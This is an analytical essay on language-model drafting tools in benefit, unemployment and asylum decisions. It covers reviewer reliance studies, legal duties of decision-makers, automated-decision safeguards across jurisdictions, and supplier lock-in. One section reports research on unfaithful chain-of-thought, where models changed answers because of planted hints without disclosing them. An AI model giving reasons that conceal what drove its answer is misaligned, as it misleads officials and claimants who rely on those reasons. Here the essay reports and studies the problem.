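In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how caseworkers respond to correct and incorrect chatbot suggestions. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food aid, based on mistakes that agencies commonly make. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers had selected these suggestions in advance from text generated by language models, and controlled the share that were correct, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

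The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers averaged 57% with the worst chatbots (53% to 73% accurate) and 76% with the best (at least 96% accurate). The suggestions helped on average, but even caseworkers with the best chatbots got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The researchers call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

The study examined 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, to separate errors the caseworkers missed from answers the suggestions spoiled. The last column of the table below, calculated from the study's results, gives the share of wrong suggestions at which the chatbot would stop helping.

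| Questions | Right when unaided | Right after a right suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot stops helping if wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 19% of the time |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 44% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 83% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 64% |

Caseworkers knew so little about the hard questions that even a poor chatbot would help them. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion led many people to answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. An agency could therefore do harm by adding a mediocre tool to work its staff already do well, though four easy questions are too few to show exactly where the harm begins.

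At the rates for all 35 questions, people using a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would make about 325 errors in 1,000 answers. They would make about 620 working alone, and 100 if they copied every suggestion. They did better with the chatbot than alone, but much worse than the chatbot itself, because they rejected good advice as well as bad. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they followed its advice about 70% of the time whether it was good or bad.

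These caseworkers lacked the first condition for effective review, a way to check the suggestions. The researchers had asked them not to use outside tools, and the suggestions quoted no policy. Because the caseworkers covered many programmes, they were also less expert in food aid than the government staff who decide claims, and 37% of them failed a demanding attention test. The low catch rate is therefore a reason to distrust review from memory, but a referee with the statute open might do much better. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding verbatim quotations from policy, but note that caseworkers need time and motivation to read them.

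Expertise alone does not solve the problem. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical site epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors dealt inadequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. If 13 to 15 is the count for each faulty draft, the doctors caught about 25% to 35% of the errors, a smaller share than in the worked example.

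Evidence from a statistical tool, rather than a language model, suggests that officials can also make decisions worse by departing from good advice. Sweden's employment service uses the tool to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work and to recommend job programmes for those at greatest risk of long unemployment. Its booking system assigns jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) used this near-random assignment to estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the tool.

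Employment among people left to look for work on their own was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's recommendations, which suggests that caseworkers had not assigned programmes to some of the people who most needed them. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool on this measure. Caseworkers' departures from the tool's advice also reduced employment overall.

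Some of these overrides may have been deliberate choices about whom to help. When caseworkers withheld a programme because they expected the person to find work anyway, their predictions were better than chance, so poor forecasting does not explain the whole result. The tool also recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers partly corrected this by sending more Swedes to programmes, but the employment of those Swedes then fell. An agency has to know what its officials were trying to achieve before it counts an override as an error.

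### The Colorado trial

Reviewers in Colorado worked under much better conditions. The tool there drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers, not decisions. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators work through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs, alternating weekly between using the tool and working alone. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. Quality staff and senior managers then compared the questionnaires side by side without knowing who or what had written them.

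The tool made no measurable difference to average quality, and it saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance. It sped up claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones, adjudicators used the time saved to edit the draft so that it focused on the important points. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the same difficulty with drafted medical messages, where errors and unnecessary details can give doctors more to edit.

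Review improved the drafts. Adjudicators used 22% of them unchanged and discarded only 1%, and the quality staff clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's originals. Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias, but they did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so the trial could not measure how often adjudicators catch them. A draft used unchanged might have been good, or the adjudicator might have overlooked a missing question.

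Edit logs also cannot show how often reviewers catch the model's errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. But a doctor might rewrite half a note for style or change a single word to correct a dose. To measure how often errors are caught, an agency could mix drafts containing known errors into a set of closed cases and have its referees review them all. It should also include correct drafts, to see how many the referees make worse.

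The Colorado trial also shows how easily an agency could overestimate a tool's benefit by comparing its output only with past work. Quality staff preferred the model's unedited questions to those the department had originally sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and the originals in 31%, though with so few comparisons that gap could still be chance. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators in the trial wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators were relatively experienced, they had no backlog, and the trial software put the claim details in one place. Knowing that someone would assess their work may also have made them more careful.

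The department could perhaps have achieved much of the improvement by giving its staff more time and a better screen. The 60 or 200 unaided errors in the earlier table are therefore not fixed properties of human judgement. An agency should compare a model plus 30 minutes of review with an unaided official who gets those 30 minutes for the case, along with any money saved by not buying the tool.

The tool may still help weaker adjudicators. Two of the eight said it often found topics they would have missed, and the quality staff strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Their work had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, and using it closed the gap. This is promising for agencies with many new recruits, but the evidence comes from only two people.

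All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. These opinions are weak evidence of its effect, as was the British asylum caseworkers' confidence in their summaries. Enthusiasm may also fade. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of the real Los Angeles chatbot.

### How a draft steers its reader

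Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A caseworker who opens the warehouse file without a draft has to decide whether the woman had good cause, but if he starts with a draft denial, he is more likely to look for errors in it. He stops checking once he finds that its reasons fit together. The draft also determines which facts he reads first, so when he does turn to the file, he tends to look for the passages the draft mentions.

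*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found both anchoring and automation bias among people assessing pathology images with AI advice. Time pressure increased the advice's influence. People who reported more professional experience relied on it less, though this may also lead them to ignore good advice. On this evidence, an agency would increase anchoring both by hiring novices and by shortening their reviews.

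A reader who starts from the draft can doubt a false statement and look it up, but when the draft omits something, there is no sentence for him to doubt. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical notes, also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so people can be very good at catching some kinds of mistakes.

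A single catch rate hides this difference. Of the 100 wrong drafts in the earlier example, suppose 60 contain false statements, of which the referee catches 70%, and 40 contain omissions, of which he catches 20%. He corrects 42 drafts with false statements and 8 with omissions, or 50 altogether. Now suppose a newer model makes no false statements but omits facts as often. Wrong drafts fall from 100 to 40, but the referee's catch rate falls from 50% to 20%. He misses 32 wrong drafts and spoils 19 correct ones, so final errors drop only from 68 to 51. As models improve, an agency may need to change what its reviewers look for.

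### Other ways to divide the work

An official could decide the case before seeing the model's draft. For example, a Nevada referee who has just heard the witnesses could take a minute or two to write down a provisional outcome and his main reason before opening the model's ruling. If the model reached the opposite outcome, he would then notice the disagreement before approving the ruling.

Suppose the referee would get 200 appeals in 1,000 wrong on his own, the model gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each appeal is either allowed or denied, they will disagree in 260 cases and both be wrong in 20. If he settles four-fifths of the disagreements correctly, 52 of those cases will still be wrong, which brings the total to 72 errors. That is close to the 68 in the original example, but now the agency has a list of 260 cases that deserve a closer look. If the referee and the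 model tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on more wrong answers and the total will be higher.

Asking officials to decide a case before they see the model's draft has a drawback, because people also cling to their own first answers. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, when about 50% might be rational. Deciding first may therefore help officials catch more of the model's errors but lead them to change some drafts that were correct. It also saves less time, since officials have to think the case through before the model can help. An agency might reserve this approach for disputed facts and open-ended standards, and let officials start with the draft when only a filing deadline is at issue.

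Alternatively, the model could write the best argument for each side and leave the caseworker to choose. For the warehouse claim, one argument would be that the text message was a request, and the other that it was only a complaint. Posner and Saran cite work in which GPT-4o accurately predicted the outcomes of legal cases when given the facts and model-written arguments for each party. This result does not show whether an official decides better after reading such arguments.

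Giving the reviewer two opposed arguments instead of one draft should weaken anchoring, because neither is presented as the answer. But two arguments take longer to read, and a model told to argue both sides may make a hopeless position seem reasonable. Both arguments will also omit anything the search failed to retrieve, such as a relevant text message.

In a third arrangement, an official writes the decision and software checks it. The US Social Security Administration has done this for years with a system called Insight. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes its use in disability appeals. A judge usually gives instructions to a decision writer, who prepares a draft and returns it for review. At any point, staff can run Insight on the draft to check for about 30 kinds of possible problem.

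Insight is older than today's language models and much narrower. It extracts the findings and reasons from the text, adds information from the agency's records, and applies fixed rules and machine learning. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related regulation cited in the draft and flag the regulation if it doesn't apply. It doesn't decide any part of the claim or propose a correction, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat an alert as the start of their own analysis.

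The agency took similar care with a separate model that estimated each claimant's chance of winning. It used the model to move likely winners up the queue but did not show adjudicators the estimates, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. The precaution was sensible because the model overestimated how many cases would succeed.

Appeals staff have had Insight since late 2017, and hearings staff since late 2018. The agency's internal studies associate its use with better decisions and more efficient work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Insight also had an unusually favourable setting, because disability decisions must follow five steps in a fixed order and staff write them from templates, so the software can locate each finding. A ruling on "good cause" has no such structure, although a language model could probably handle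 looser text.

A checker of this kind leaves the first judgement to the official, which is its main advantage where the law gives him discretion. It does not reduce his drafting, so it would have done little for Nevada's pandemic backlog. Staff who use it can also show automation bias. Green describes people who fail to act because a system gave no alert. In the same way, a decision writer who sees none of the 30 warnings may assume the draft is sound and not reread the file for an exhibit that he and the software both missed.

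## What the law requires of a decision

A court can set a decision aside because of how the agency reached it, even if the draft was accurate and a caseworker checked it. Judges usually leave the merits to the official and look at whether the right person made the decision, kept an open mind, heard the person affected, and gave the real reasons for it. Courts developed these requirements for human officials, and few have yet had to apply them to text from a language model.

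### The authorised official must decide

An official with a statutory power can't delegate it unless the law allows it, but may have help in using it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over charges at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". It added that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence if the deciding official personally considers and appraises it. A model's summary of a case file could count as sifting. A caseworker who signs a draft denial without considering the evidence hasn't appraised it, though American courts have since let officials rely on staff summaries of long records.

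British ministers can leave decisions to their civil servants because the civil servants answer to them. It would be hard to treat a supplier's model as a civil servant. But Parliament can authorise a machine to make decisions, as it did in the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Under a law like that, people can challenge a decision for being bad or unfair, but not because a machine made it.

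In 2014 an Australian tax official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to release a man named Pintarich from the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. In 2018, two of three Federal Court judges held that he could not rely on the letter, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The third judge objected that the law had to adapt to automated decisions. On the majority's reasoning, a draft that a referee signs without thinking about it may not be a decision. That would help a claimant who wants to overturn a denial, but it could also take away an award that another claimant has already relied on.

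It is hard to prove that an official didn't think about a decision before signing it. When the stockyards dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision and how far he had consulted his staff. Judges generally presume that an official who signed a decision also made it. Case-management software may weaken that presumption, because a log showing that a referee signed a draft 40 seconds after it appeared and never opened the file would be better evidence than his recollection.

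### A fixed policy must leave room for exceptions

Lawyers say that an official fetters his discretion when he follows a policy so rigidly that he won't consider an exception. The leading British case concerned a company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The Board of Trade refused it a grant because it never paid grants on items costing less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970, ruling that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to call a rule, as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

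A sentence in a system prompt can break this requirement even if the agency wrote it and had the power to adopt it as policy. If lack of childcare counts as good cause under the prompt only after a written request for other hours, the model will draft a denial for a parent whose employer had told staff not to put such requests in writing. The caseworker can make an exception only if he knows that the draft applied a policy and that he may depart from it. The agency could help by having the model list anything unusual about the case alongside its draft.

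It is less clear how a court would treat a tendency that nobody adopted, such as GPT-5 giving the same answer 100 times out of 100 when applying an open-ended standard. With no policy to review, a judge might ask whether anyone considered this claimant's circumstances, which would depend on what the caseworker did before signing.

### The claimant must be heard

*Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) gave American welfare recipients the right to a hearing before an agency stops their payments. They must be able to answer the case against them, and the decision-maker must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court set out what judges should weigh when someone wants an extra safeguard: how much the person stands to lose, how far the safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. The Court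 then allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing.

Suppose the warehouse worker wants to see the model's summary before the caseworker decides. The *Mathews* test seems to favour her. She may lose several months' income, and she is the person most likely to notice that her text message is missing from it. Sending her a page or two costs almost nothing, although waiting for her reply would take time.

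In Nevada, the model drafts its ruling after the hearing, so a claimant has no chance to answer a mistake that first appears in the draft, even one that may decide her appeal.

### The reasons must be the real ones

Claimants use a statement of reasons to judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and courts use it to check the decision. Neither can do this properly if the real reasons were different. In 1995 an officer of Westminster council swore in court that he had refused to house a family named Ermakov on grounds other than those in his letter, and the English Court of Appeal overturned the refusal. The court held that an authority may clarify its reasons later but ordinarily can't replace them. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had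 contrived it.

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. A draft can give reasons that are clear, relevant and legally sufficient without being faithful. Bea, the parent in the earlier example, did ask for other hours but described this in two broken sentences. The draft might deny her claim because she "has not shown that she sought an alternative schedule". If the model would have allowed the claim had the same facts been written in fluent English, her English decided the outcome, and a reader could not tell this from the draft.

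The standard test works in the same way. Researchers add something to a question that should not affect the answer, keep the cases in which the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions the addition. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a caseworker can't assume that a thorough explanation discloses what influenced the answer.

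Both models are now old, and planted hints make an unfaithful explanation easy to produce. The problem seems rarer without hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and then asked the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes both times and argued coherently for each answer. GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers like these on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason first, did so on only 0.04%. Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is so hard that they have to work it out in writing. A model's reasons may therefore be more faithful on a complicated statutory test than on a simple question of credibility, which the model can answer without written steps.

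Defenders of drafting tools reply, correctly, that people also write their reasons after deciding. Spamann and Klöhn's (2016) experiment with the war crimes appeal supports this. The federal judges in it responded to the defendant's character rather than to precedent, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention his character, so those reasons were unfaithful by the test that researchers apply to models.

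The law has long tolerated officials who reach a decision before working out their reasons, partly because an official who writes his own reasons has at least tried to justify the result and may change his mind if he can't. An official who signs a model's reasons has skipped that step, though he can still adopt them as his own. American trial judges sometimes copy their findings word for word from a draft by the winning side's lawyers. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court criticised this practice but accepted that the findings were still the court's. The trial judge in that case had heard the witnesses, announced his decision before asking for the draft, and let the other side respond to it.

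On that view, it matters little whether a draft describes how the model actually reached its answer, provided that the caseworker made the decision himself and agrees with the reasons. If he didn't make it himself, the letter gives the claimant reasons that nobody acted on. A court can't tell from the model's explanation or his signature whether he did, but a short note in his own words, written before he opened the draft, would be fairly good evidence.

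### The legal opinion on the British asylum tools

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* is the fullest attempt to apply such principles to working language-model tools. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote this opinion for Open Rights Group. They signed it on 22 February 2026, and the group published it in March. It is legal advice to a campaigning client, not a ruling, and it relies on public information from before the interview summariser went live.

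The barristers are concerned about caseworkers who rely on an AI summary instead of considering the whole transcript. A caseworker has a duty to consider every relevant fact, and in their view he can't leave that to an AI tool. If the summary omitted the police visit on page 31 and he never read that page, the refusal would be open to challenge even if his reasoning on the remaining facts was faultless. The barristers accept that he acts lawfully if he reads a summary and then properly considers the whole transcript. They also don't argue that the Home Office has handed decisions to a machine or fettered its caseworkers' discretion. They understand that caseworkers use the tools as aids, but say their view could change depending on how staff use them in practice.

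The barristers' argument on inquiry concerns the decision to adopt the tools. British public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act, a duty named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. The barristers consider it especially demanding here because a mistake could send someone back to torture. They argue that the Home Office should measure how often the tools are wrong, how they affect the quality of decisions and whether they are biased, compare them with alternatives that don't use AI, and keep monitoring them after launch. The department has done some of this. But for the policy search tool, they found only a survey in which 5% of users lacked confidence in its accuracy, which doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

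On fairness, they argue that claimants have a right to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claims, and to receive the output. Caseworkers have always made private notes on a transcript without sending them to the claimant for comment, but a model's summary is different because a caseworker may read it instead of the transcript. The claimant is also well placed to correct a summary of her own words. The argument is weaker for the policy search tool, which summarises country information that she did not supply.

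Data protection law gives people rights to see and correct information about themselves. Asylum interviews often cover politics, religion or sexuality, and the law protects such information more strictly. The barristers conclude that the Home Office breaches the law whenever the tool produces an inaccurate summary of personal data. That seems too strong, because the accuracy principle requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors, not to avoid them all. Their argument about access is better, because the exemption for immigration control applies only where disclosure would be likely to prejudice that control, and it is hard to see how showing applicants summaries of their own interviews would do so.

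The equality argument is more tentative. Public bodies must consider how a new practice could affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In a 2020 judgment on police use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal stressed that this duty concerns the process, not the outcome. The Home Office assessed the pilots' effect on equality but refused to publish the assessment, so the barristers say only that they can't be satisfied that it met the duty.

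They also consider Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and requires a rigorous assessment before a state removes someone who may face it. They think letting AI determine asylum claims would breach Article 3, but using AI as an aid would not necessarily do so if there were human review and adequate safeguards.

The Home Office holds that it doesn't need to tell claimants about the summariser. In reply to a freedom of information request, it described the summary as "an additional aide" that doesn't remove the requirement to review the full transcript. It withheld the prompt on security grounds, a concern the barristers find hard to understand. They also say they can find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, although the reply they quote states such a requirement for transcripts. The real disagreement is over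 whether anyone makes sure caseworkers follow that requirement. Even if they all do, there is still an argument for telling claimants, because a summary can influence how a caseworker reads a transcript.

No court appears to have ruled on either tool. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports Open Rights Group's view that the opinion makes it possible for applicants to bring challenges. But an applicant who doesn't know that the Home Office used AI on her claim has little reason to bring one.

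### When special safeguards cover a signed draft

The requirements described so far apply to every official decision, whether or not software is used. Several jurisdictions have added safeguards for automated decisions or for AI. The table shows whether these safeguards would cover a denial of benefits that a model drafts and an official signs, both when the official works through the case personally and when the official only approves the draft.

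| Source of the safeguards | What triggers them | He works through the case | He only approves the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A solely automated decision, which can include a score that others rely on heavily | Outside | Probably inside |
| EU AI Act | A system intended for assessing benefit or asylum claims | Inside, once the duties apply | Inside, once the duties apply |
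| British data protection law | No meaningful human involvement | Outside | Probably inside |
| US federal policy on high-impact AI | Output that is a principal basis for a federal agency's decision | Uncertain | Inside |
| New Zealand's welfare standard | No substantial human involvement | Outside | Probably inside |

### The European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to argue that an official's signature is enough to take a decision outside the rule. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, which had calculated a score that a bank used to refuse someone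 a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA and the bank could each have said the other was responsible, leaving the applicant without protection.

A draft ruling leaves the official less to decide than a credit score does, since it contains both the outcome and the reasons. If referees almost always sign the model's drafts, a claimant could argue that the referees draw strongly on them, and the agency would need evidence of real review to rebut her argument. The court has not yet applied its reasoning to a language model's draft.

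In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. For a language model, this kind of explanation is better than one the model generates when asked for its reasons. An agency could rerun Bea's file with only her wording improved and tell her whether the outcome changed. Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right to an explanation, because a court or regulator can examine the disputed material and decide what to disclose.

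The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, so it still covers a tool whose output a person reviews. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. Authorities that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them and must tell the people affected about their use. Someone who receives a significant adverse decision based on a system's output can demand an explanation of the system's role. The British barristers tried to derive these same duties from general principles.

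Summarisers might be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A supplier could claim this exemption, but a summariser that omits a decisive fact does much more than prepare the file. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

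### Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions that Britain had inherited from the EU, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, provided that they tell people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, which appear in many asylum files. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This definition should cover decisions that an official signs without thinking. But a caseworker who conscientiously decides on the basis of a faulty summary has been meaningfully involved, so the claimant would have to rely on the general principles in the barristers' opinion.

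The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the use of AI in public decisions. It calls a legal framework for such decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*.

American claimants depend mainly on the constitutional right to due process, which applies however an agency makes its decision. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho held that the state had violated that right by setting disabled people's care budgets with an unreliable formula and without giving them an adequate way to challenge the result. The formula was much simpler than a language model, but people challenging a decision made with a language model would face a similar difficulty.

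Federal agencies must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It classes an AI system as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, whether or not a person oversees that decision. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems, including testing, human oversight and a route for appeals. If they did not, they had to stop using the systems unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum does not govern state agencies, so it does not apply to Nevada's appeals tool. However, federal law requires states to give a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to people whose unemployment claims are denied. A claimant might argue that a referee who merely signs the tool's draft has not given her one.

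### New Zealand's 2026 Act

New Zealand has gone furthest in authorising automated welfare decisions. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act in May 2026 under urgency, which let it skip the usual committee stage and public submissions. The Act lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions it covers. The explanatory note to the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* says the previous law contained discretionary powers that stood in the way of further automation. The bill removed the old limits on which matters the ministry could automate. It therefore meets the first legal requirement, that the system have authority to decide.

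The ministry's stated plans are much narrower. Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, says in *Modernising our processes* that it will automate only decisions with clear criteria that require no discretion, and that the technology is not generative AI. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (1 July 2026) describes an early use, in yearly reviews of two benefits for people raising other people's children. The system continues a payment if the recipient confirms online that nothing has changed, and can suspend it if they don't reply in time.

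Suspending payments when someone doesn't reply is easy to automate, but that person may not have replied because they were in hospital. The Ministry of Social Development's disclosure statement to Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), acknowledges that people may lose income this way. It also records that the Privacy Commissioner remained concerned about such a general power. At a committee hearing in June, officials defended automating some decisions as a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026).

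The main safeguard is the ministry's own standard for automated decisions, published in May in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). It requires the ministry to check for bias and accuracy, tell people about an automated decision and who is accountable for it, and have any challenge reviewed by a person with the power to correct the decision. This is more protection than British asylum claimants get, but the standard does not rule out automating discretion. Before doing so, the ministry must identify any legal risks, which the manager responsible for the process may then remove, reduce or accept.

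The bill required the ministry to consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission on this standard and to cover seven topics in it, including bias and human oversight, but left the ministry to decide what the standard says about each. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) therefore overstates the ministry's freedom when it objects that the ministry can change the standard whenever it likes, without Parliament. The group is right, however, that the ministry draws the line between straightforward and complex decisions.

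The standard covers a model-drafted decision only if there was "no substantial human involvement", and it does not define "substantial". If the ministry can't remove or sufficiently reduce bias in an automated process, it must add substantial human involvement. The decision then no longer counts as automated, so the standard's duties to give notice, monitor the system and provide human review stop applying, even though the official may still see the biased output. If the ministry adopted a drafting tool, the claimants at greatest risk of bias could lose these protections because an official had started signing the drafts, though they would keep their ordinary rights of review and appeal.

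In *Yorston v Attorney General* (2026), an automated system had made errors in a report of a man's criminal convictions. New Zealand's Court of Appeal held the Ministry of Justice responsible for the system's accuracy and rejected the argument that judges could not review a machine's errors, as Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* recounts. The appeal still failed because the issues no longer had any practical effect.

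In April 2026, the Law Commission (2026) announced a review of automated decision-making across New Zealand's government, and wider reform may follow. The Commission defines automated decision-making as using digital technologies "to assist decision-making processes". This would include a model's summary or draft, even if an official reads every page of the file before signing.

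## What lock-in means and how it would arise

Lock-in occurs when a practice persists because reversing it has become too difficult, whether or not anyone still wants it. A parliament that authorises automated decisions can withdraw that authority with another vote, but by then the agency may have no staff left who know how to make the decisions.

An agency is locked in to a tool if it keeps the tool only because going back to its old arrangements would be too difficult or expensive. An agency that would keep the tool even if it could restore those arrangements tomorrow, with the same staff and skills as before and no expense or disruption, is not locked in. It may still rely on the tool heavily, much as it relies on email.

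Suppose an agency's tool costs $900,000 a year and a rival would do the same work for $700,000. In the first month, switching costs $50,000 and pays for itself in three months. A few years later, switching costs $1 million and would take five years to pay off, so the agency stays with a product it would no longer choose. Money already spent doesn't count towards the cost of reversal. Nevada had paid $1.1 million for its appeals tool by March 2026, and that money is spent whether or not the state keeps the tool.

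### Leaving a supplier

A state unemployment office that wants to move its drafting tool to another company may have years left on its contract. The supplier's system may store the search index of past rulings, and the record of every correction referees have made, in a format no other product can read. The prompts will contain dozens of small fixes specific to the current model, such as an instruction not to treat an unanswered question as a refusal, and nobody can say in advance which of them another model will need.

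Switching costs can also weaken oversight, because an audit that finds errors puts little pressure on a supplier whose customer can't leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model in which harder switching makes a customer's monitoring less effective and gives the supplier less reason to fix faults. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any agency is locked in. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the details of governments' contracts for language models are often undisclosed, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an agency is locked in.

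Some evidence on switching comes from software developers. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes developers made after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced it would withdraw a model. Where developers named the new model, only 8% had moved to another company, and another 16% had added a second company's model alongside the first.

The low figure doesn't show that leaving was difficult, because applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of six new lines of code to move. Many developers probably stayed because the same company's next model was good enough. Applications that used a fine-tuned model, meaning one given extra training on the customer's own examples, needed nearly 700 new lines because the extra training did not carry over. An agency that fine-tunes a rented model on its past decisions would be in that position.

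One company's experience suggests that prompts tie a customer to a model less than one might expect. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how the software firm Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tested 11 candidates and chose a model from Alibaba as the main replacement. They estimated that its share of correct answers was 6 percentage points higher than the old model's on one test set and 10 points higher on the other, and it cost less. They also tried several ways of rewriting the old prompt for another candidate, an Amazon model, but none was clearly better than the original.

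Casey and colleagues expect their method to work for any system with "a reasonably well-defined concept of correctness". An agency could use it for questions about income limits, but for rulings on "good cause" the agency would first have to decide whether a new model that allows more claims is better or worse than the old one.

How hard it is for an agency to leave a supplier also depends on what the agency buys. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that customers are generally less locked in when they depend on a company for AI infrastructure than when they depend on it for a finished application, because several companies offer comparable models and customers can move their own code to another supplier. On this view, an agency that writes its own prompts and rents only the model can leave fairly easily, while one that buys a complete casework product has to replace the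 prompts, the search function and the screens its staff use all at once.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

An agency that rents a model also faces the opposite problem, because it can't keep the model as long as it likes. Microsoft, whose cloud service reportedly hosts the British asylum tools, generally retires a model 18 months after release and does not grant extensions. It automatically moves customers on its standard service to a replacement. Customers can opt out, but their tools then stop working on the retirement date.

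The asylum tools seem to have reached this point. In January, Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reported that the interview summariser ran on GPT-4. By June, Alsherif and Deen (2026) had named GPT-4o as the model for both tools in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, and Open Rights Group did the same in October. The Home Office has never publicly named the model.

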